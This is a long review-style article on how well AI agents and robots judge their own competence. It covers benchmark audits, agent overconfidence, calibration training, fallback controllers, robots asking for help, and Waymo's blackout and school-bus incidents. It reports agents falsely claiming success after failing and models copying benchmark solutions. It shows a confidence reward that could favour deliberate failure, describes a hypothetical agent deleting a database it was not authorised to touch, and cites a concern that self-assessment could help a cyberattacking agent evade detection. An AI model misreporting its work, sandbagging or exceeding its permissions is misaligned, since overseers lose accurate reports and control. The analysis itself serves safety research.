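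Lenient tests make the real gap wider than the measured one because they pass incomplete fixes. If nine of GPT's 35 successes were incomplete, its real success rate would be 26%, before any correction for correct fixes marked as failures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post that audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help, lists lenient tests among the most common faults. Agents may also have copied some of their successful solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

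Tests that reject good work make the size of the overconfidence uncertain, but they are not the reason reviewers can hardly tell good work from bad. Wrongly rejected fixes add noise to the AUROC, and the effect can be estimated by assuming that reviewers were as confident in those fixes as in accepted ones. On that estimate, even if all 30 broken tasks had rejected correct work, the true AUROC on review would be 0.65 for GPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.58 for Claude. On the moderate assumption it would be 0.60, 0.51 and 0.56.

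Barkan and colleagues' third experiment has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Faulty tests could therefore account for up to about 16 points of a model's overconfidence on that benchmark. The audit also found that leading models could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory, which raises success rates and makes overconfidence look smaller. Neither audit covered BigCodeBench, the source of the 193 contracts that no model could fulfil, and faulty tests may explain some of those failures.

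### Agents that report success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used benchmarks other than SWE-bench to compare what agents reported at the end of a task with the actual state of the simulated system. A customer-service agent might say that it had issued a refund when the records showed none. Across 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on some kinds of task, but in only 3% of their failures on telecoms tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, coding agents that explicitly stated whether they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

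Language models were poor at catching these false reports. Advani tested five models as judges with five kinds of prompt, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on tau2-bench, because they relied on confident closing language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. Like the failure predictors for robots, it was trained on labelled runs, so its results are more evidence that learning from past failures can work better than asking a capable model to judge.

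*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports that agents claimed much higher success rates than manual inspection confirmed. The gap was smallest for the agent that succeeded most often.

### The newest models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more recent models, but on a different kind of self-prediction, how long a task would take them. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly predicted longer times than they needed. The researchers also asked the models afterwards how long a task had taken. Removing clues about time from the record increased the typical error fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable, so these estimates depended heavily on evidence in the record.

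There appears to be no published test of whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 can predict their own success, so it is unclear whether the 2025 findings apply to them.

A newer model can be less overconfident simply because it solves more tasks, even if it is no better at judging its own chances. An agent that predicts a 73% chance of success on every task is badly overconfident if it solves 35% of them, and slightly underconfident if it solves 80%. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models tend to be overconfident mainly on difficult tasks, which fits this explanation. To learn whether newer models judge themselves better, researchers would have to measure AUROC on tasks that those models still often fail.

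### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary training rewards a model for right answers and treats a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know", so guessing always pays. A simple remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong one. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Using the penalty in training turns Chow's rule into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods of this type: TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method, RLEC, is meant to let users choose the threshold in finer steps.

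Such training can leave a model stuck declining to answer. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours the attempts that score above their average. If the model declines every time, all the attempts score 0 and none is above average, so training doesn't push it to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of failure and cites other groups' reports of an "abstention trap".

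Training can also directly reward the accuracy of the stated percentage. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a reward of 1 − (c − y)² is highest on average when c equals the true chance of success. On its own, this reward can favor deliberate failure. A model with an even chance of success that honestly states 50% earns 0.75, but if it fails on purpose and states 0%, it earns 1. Adding a point for each success removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then earns 1.25 on average, while deliberate failure still earns 1.

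*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives a family of rewards that models cannot exploit in this way. In a simple example from this family, a model that states a confidence of 0.9 receives 0.9 if its answer is right and loses 1.4 if it is wrong, while a model that states a confidence of 0 receives nothing either way.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the idea to whole tasks. A small language model with 7 billion parameters carried out household chores in a text-based game called ALFWorld and stated its confidence at every step. Training rewarded the model for succeeding and for stating confidence at each step that matched the final outcome.

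Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. Much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Brier scores after training were between 0.044 and 0.054, while a constant confidence of 5.7% would have scored 0.054.

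Discrimination also improved somewhat, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then separated the two abilities that this figure combines, which are recognising which tasks are likely to fail and recognising which of several attempts at the same task is going badly. The agent improved at ranking tasks. Within a single task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no significant gain. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent got better at judging attempts in the first few steps, but that gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

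The result raises a doubt similar to the one about P(IK), because an agent can learn which tasks are hard for it without learning to notice that its current attempt has gone wrong. Even the ranking had limited practical value in ALFWorld. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on, its success rate was 36% before training and 35% to 36% after. A slightly larger model showed a small gain in AUROC, but the study didn't test models of the size that companies deploy as agents.

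Barkan and colleagues point out that better self-assessment could also make an agent more dangerous. An agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so predicting which actions will succeed would help it avoid being caught.

### Able but not allowed

An agent can accurately predict that an action will succeed without being authorised to take it. Suppose a company asks an agent to make its software tests run faster and authorises it to change only the test code. The agent finds a password for the live customer database, is able to delete old records, and correctly estimates a 98% chance that doing so would speed up the tests. A rule against acting with less than 95% confidence would not stop the deletion. To prevent it, the company has to restrict what the password can do or make the agent check each action against a list of what it may change.

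## What a system should do when it is not qualified

Restricting an agent's permissions rules out some harmful actions, but a system that has correctly judged itself unqualified still has to choose what to do next. It has five main options, and each helps only under certain conditions.

| Option | When it helps |
|---|---|
| Gather more information | Another view or measurement would settle the doubt, and there is time to get it |
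| Slow down | Lower speed gives the system more time or makes an error less harmful |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller does not depend on the part that has failed |
| Stop somewhere safe | A safe place exists and the system can still reach it |
| Ask a person | Someone can answer in time and knows something that the system does not |

Which option will work depends partly on why the system is unsure. A drone that can't make out an object through glare can move sideways and look again, as Daftry and colleagues' drone did in the forest. If nothing in the drone's training data resembles the object, it may be just as unsure after taking more pictures.

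Slowing down helps with more kinds of doubt. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 28 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but only 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. On a freeway, though, a car that suddenly slows to half the speed of traffic may be hit from behind.

A simpler controller usually gets less done. In Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai's simulations, a car became much safer when it could hand control to a more cautious policy, but it reached far fewer goals. The simpler controller also has to work without whatever has failed, because a cautious policy that uses the same misaligned camera will be wrong about the same obstacles.

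### When stopping is dangerous

Driving standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't safely continue its trip. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, explains that vehicles typically do this by pulling over, for example when they can't contact a remote helper in time.

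A vehicle that stops in the wrong place can endanger people who are nowhere near it. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, 2026). San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least three Waymo cars that hindered emergency services that day, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

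A stationary car with its hazard lights on is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block an emergency vehicle. A calculation that covers only collisions and the passengers' lost time leaves out this harm. For the invented car, a collision was 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Suppose that one in 500 needless stops blocks an emergency vehicle and that this is as bad as a collision. A needless stop is then three times as bad on average as before, and the car should stop only when the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.003, instead of 0.001.

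### Keeping a safe place within reach

A drone whose camera software fails over a city can land at once, but it may come down in a tree or on a road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, criticize most earlier work for ignoring this problem or assuming that a safe fallback would always be available. Their method lets the drone make only movements that leave it a way to reach safety without the camera.

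It builds on model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller predicts where different series of movements would take the robot over the next few seconds, chooses the best series, executes its first movement and then plans again. The fallback-safe version works as follows:

1. Engineers define a recovery set, which is a set of states where the robot can stay safe without its learned perception. For a drone, this could be every state in which it is on the ground and not moving.
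2. They choose how large an error in the perception software's estimates the controller must tolerate in normal conditions.
3. At every step, the controller plans its normal route and also a fallback that reaches the recovery set within a fixed time. The fallback may use only measurements that don't depend on the perception software, such as readings from motion sensors.
4. A novelty detector monitors the perception software. Engineers use conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold, and when it raises an alarm, the robot follows the fallback plan.

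Suppose a drone flies over a forest at 5 metres per second, and its fallback must bring it down in a clearing within 10 seconds. Ignoring the time it needs to brake and descend, it must always stay within 50 metres of a clearing. It can cross a gap of 100 metres between two clearings, but it has to fly around 300 metres of unbroken forest, even when its camera is working. The guarantee therefore lengthens the route on every flight, including the great majority in which nothing fails.

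The second step involves a similar trade-off. If engineers allow for large perception errors, the robot has to keep farther from obstacles, but if they allow only for small ones, it will abandon its task more often.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In one experiment, a neural network trained on clear morning images estimated the position of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. When rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates worsened immediately, and without a fallback the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues report that their method could guarantee safety in changed conditions with few false alarms, using orders of magnitude fewer examples than were needed to train the network. The guarantee covers a whole run, not just single images. It holds even with a useless novelty detector, although the robot would then stop far too often.

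The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Disturbances such as wind must stay within known limits, and the measurements the fallback uses must always be accurate. Engineers also need trial runs in the changed conditions to set the threshold, so they have to know roughly what change to expect. Finally, reaching the recovery set is safe only if the set is defined well. "On the ground and not moving" ignores whether the vehicle is in someone's way, and a Waymo car stopped in front of a fire engine would satisfy a similar definition.

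### Asking when more than one option remains

In many cases a robot's doubt is about what somebody wants. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot that is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan and conformal prediction to decide when to ask:

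1. The language model receives a written description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next steps, A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.
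3. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. The researchers choose the cut-off from examples with known answers, so that the right option survives at the required rate.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or, if none is right, halts the robot.

With a cut-off of 0.2, for instance, if the model gave 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both would pass and the robot would ask. If the instruction had mentioned plastic and the model gave that option 0.93, the robot would act.

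The researchers used 400 calibration examples, which took 1.5 hours to label for one-step tasks and about 4 hours for longer ones. They added a margin because any one calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance. To be 99% sure that the cut-off will keep the right option at least 85% of the time, it has to keep that option in about 89% of the calibration examples. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

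KnowNo was tested on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting toy food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan, with help | 76% | 87% |
| Right plan, without help | 41% | 62% |
| Task completed, with help | 74% | 76% |
| Task completed, without help | 38% | 51% |
| How often the robot asked | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of trials |

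The plans met their targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee applies only when the written description is accurate and the robot can do what it plans. A robot arm using KnowNo could choose the right water jug and still be too weak to lift it.

The robots asked questions very often, partly because the researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. A person would have had to be available in nearly every food-sorting trial. Conformal prediction reduced the questions somewhat compared with a simpler rule, which added options from most to least likely until their probabilities reached a chosen total. The simpler rule produced the same share of correct plans but asked at 72% of steps in the food task and in 81% of kitchen trials.

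Using a worse language model mainly takes up more of people's time. In a test without a physical robot, GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E whatever they contained. Its plans were still right 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

The overall success rate also doesn't measure how reliable the robot is when it acts without asking. In the kitchen it acted alone in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans occurred when it acted alone, 39% of its unassisted decisions were wrong. The real share may be much lower, because trials in which the person halted the robot also count as failures. Anyone who wants to leave such a robot unattended would need to know its error rate when it acts alone.

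Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. That's reasonable when the question is which bowl the person meant, since nobody else knows, but much less reasonable when the question is whether a road is clear.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles. Each sends one help request an hour, and each request takes an operator two minutes. That makes 2,000 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep 33 operators busy. If something causes every vehicle to send requests 20 times as often, the company needs 667 operators.

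A company that had hired 100 operators, three times its normal need, would still be overwhelmed. At the higher rate, each vehicle drives for only about a minute between requests. A hundred operators can answer 3,000 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer every 20 minutes. In that time it drives for one minute, receives help for two and waits for 17. At any moment, about 850 vehicles are stopped in the road, waiting for an operator.

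Something like this happened in San Francisco during the power cut. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed, and they wait for the reply. A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) described how the day went:

| Time on December 20 | Event |
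|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and for some hours the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that, under the regulator's definition, a car could not end without outside help. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand fits the filing, which reports that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. Waymo at first refused to give the regulator the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according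 to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The cars usually crossed dark signals without a long stop. They crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four signals crossed, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

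Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. His description is fair, but it covers only part of the problem. It is sensible for a single car to pause at a dark junction to check, and no car could detect from its own camera that hundreds of others were sending the same request. But Waymo had designed the system to make cars wait for a reply, and it had chosen that rule when its fleet was much smaller.

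Chow's rule gives deferral a fixed cost, but here each car's cost depended on how many others were deferring. If a long queue raises the invented car's cost of deferring from 0.2 to 0.9, it should defer only when the probability of an obstacle is between 0.0009 and 0.1, and otherwise decide for itself. This range is much narrower than before. The car needs an estimate of the current waiting time, which the company could send it.

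Waymo's remedies work at the fleet level. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now alerts staff, who can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Marking an area this way in effect lets cars cross with less certainty. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agents' answers had stopped a car from making a mistake, a figure that Waymo's two accounts of the outage don't include.

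Outsiders also cannot work out how much spare capacity the company has. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request took two minutes, as in the invented example, the agents could answer 2,100 requests an hour, or 0.7 per car. But all seven companies in the Markey report refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Cummings also wants federal rules that require backup for remote operations. An earthquake would be harder to handle than the outage, since it could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic signals. Adding more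 remote agents might not be enough in an earthquake. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who helps one car at a time may be helping a car that still can't move because another is in its way.

A remedy for dark signals does little about other events that disrupt many cars at once. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July in 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service again on a stormy day in November because several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Stopping is better than driving into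 deep water, which one of its cars did in April, but a city still has to deal with the stopped cars.

### How people use a robot's self-assessment

Even when a person is available, a good self-assessment only helps if the person acts on it sensibly. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, divide the exchange into four stages and propose measurements for each:

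1. The robot assesses its own proficiency.
2. It communicates the result to the person.
3. The person forms an understanding of what the robot can do.
4. The robot estimates the person's intentions, values and assessments.

Most research on self-assessment measures only the first stage. Competence-aware systems, which learn from a supervisor's responses, also cover part of the fourth.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, studied how people respond to a robot's report of its own proficiency. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Each person could switch at any time between steering the robot and letting it drive itself. Hitting a crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. The map showed only what the robot had already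 sensed.

Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in one of five grades from "very bad" to "very good". In half the conditions, the robot based its report on FaMSeC's outcome score, which it calculated after simulating the task 100 times. In the other half, the software picked a grade at random. Some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that made random moves half the time. No participant knew which kind of robot or report they had. Everyone also did a set of tasks without any reports.

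Participants started each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they gave up, and a tenth of a point for every move they made by hand. Making 30 moves by hand therefore lost them as many points as giving up, so they had a reason to rely on the robot when they thought it would succeed.

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. However, their test statistic and sample size give about 0.15, which is rather weak. People also gave up more often when they had a report, so the reports may have turned some failures into abandoned tasks instead of successes. That can still be an improvement if the team would otherwise have lost the robot.

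Informed reports didn't significantly increase people's stated trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). Good driving greatly increased both. This seems healthy, since a report that a task looks hard should not make anyone trust the robot more. Behaviour is a better measure of whether the reports worked, and people clearly steered more when the robot reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence.

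Unfortunately, participants tended to act on the robot's report whether or not it was accurate. When a robot reported "very good" at random, they gave it too much control. They had only about eight tasks, so they had little chance to learn that a robot's reports were worthless, and people who work with the same robot for months might do better. But the result is a reason not to show people a confidence figure that nobody has checked. A bad self-assessment can be worse than none, because it can lead people to stop watching the robot or to take over a job it would have done well.

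The participants could also take as long as they liked, whereas a driver may have only seconds. In the research that Gurău and colleagues cited, a driver could need 15 seconds to take over, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 225 metres in that time. If the car's failure predictor gives five seconds of warning, then besides alerting the driver, the car needs a fallback of its own until the driver takes over.

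In Tempe, the alert came too late for the operator to react. She also wasn't watching the road, so she had no chance to see the danger before the software detected it. Earlier alerts would give operators time to react, but they would not necessarily keep them watching the road, because someone who can count on being alerted has less reason to pay attention.

### When the person knows less than the machine

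One objection to asking for help is that it may replace the decision of a machine that has watched the whole scene with that of a person who has just been asked about it. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children, as the law required. It then asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, replied "No". The NTSB found that the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

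The car's software was not generally good at handling stopped school buses. Waymo had recalled its vehicles the month before because they had illegally passed school buses in Texas at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Still, in this instance the car was doing the right thing until it got an answer.

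The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. A typical delay is unlikely to explain the mistake, because Waymo reports a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its US agents, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A yes-or-no question may be part of the problem, because it encourages a quick answer and leaves out what made the car stop.

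All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. To do that reliably, a car has to treat the reply as evidence and combine it with its own estimate. Suppose the car thinks there is a 60% chance that the signals are active. Agents answer "No" to 5% of active signals and to 95% of inactive ones. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

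0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.07.

An agent who is right 95% of the time greatly reduces the car's doubt, but the remaining 7% probability that the signal is active is still far above a threshold of 0.001, so the car should stay where it is. For a single "No" to be enough, agents would have to miss fewer than about one active signal in 1,600. Even two "No" answers, from agents who each miss 5% of active signals and make independent mistakes, would lower the probability only to about 0.4%, which is still too high.

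This calculation relies on the car's 60% estimate being roughly right. If the car is badly overconfident that the signals are active, it will ignore good advice and block the road, even though the purpose of asking was to get around the car's mistakes. A company could address this by requiring much stronger evidence to make the car less cautious than to make it more cautious. The car would stay stopped after an agent's "Yes", whatever its own estimate was, but would act on a "No" only if it also saw supporting evidence, such as stop arms that have folded back in.

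The objection is weakest where the person has information or authority that the machine lacks. Only the owner of the bowls knows which one she meant, and only the company can decide whether its agent may touch the customer database. The objection is much stronger for questions about what is on the road, where the remote agent sees less than the car's sensors detect and has less time to look. A company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into its remote agents' normal work and measure how often the agents are wrong. Engineers already test failure predictors this way. The car needs the agents' error rate to calculate how much a reply should change its decision.
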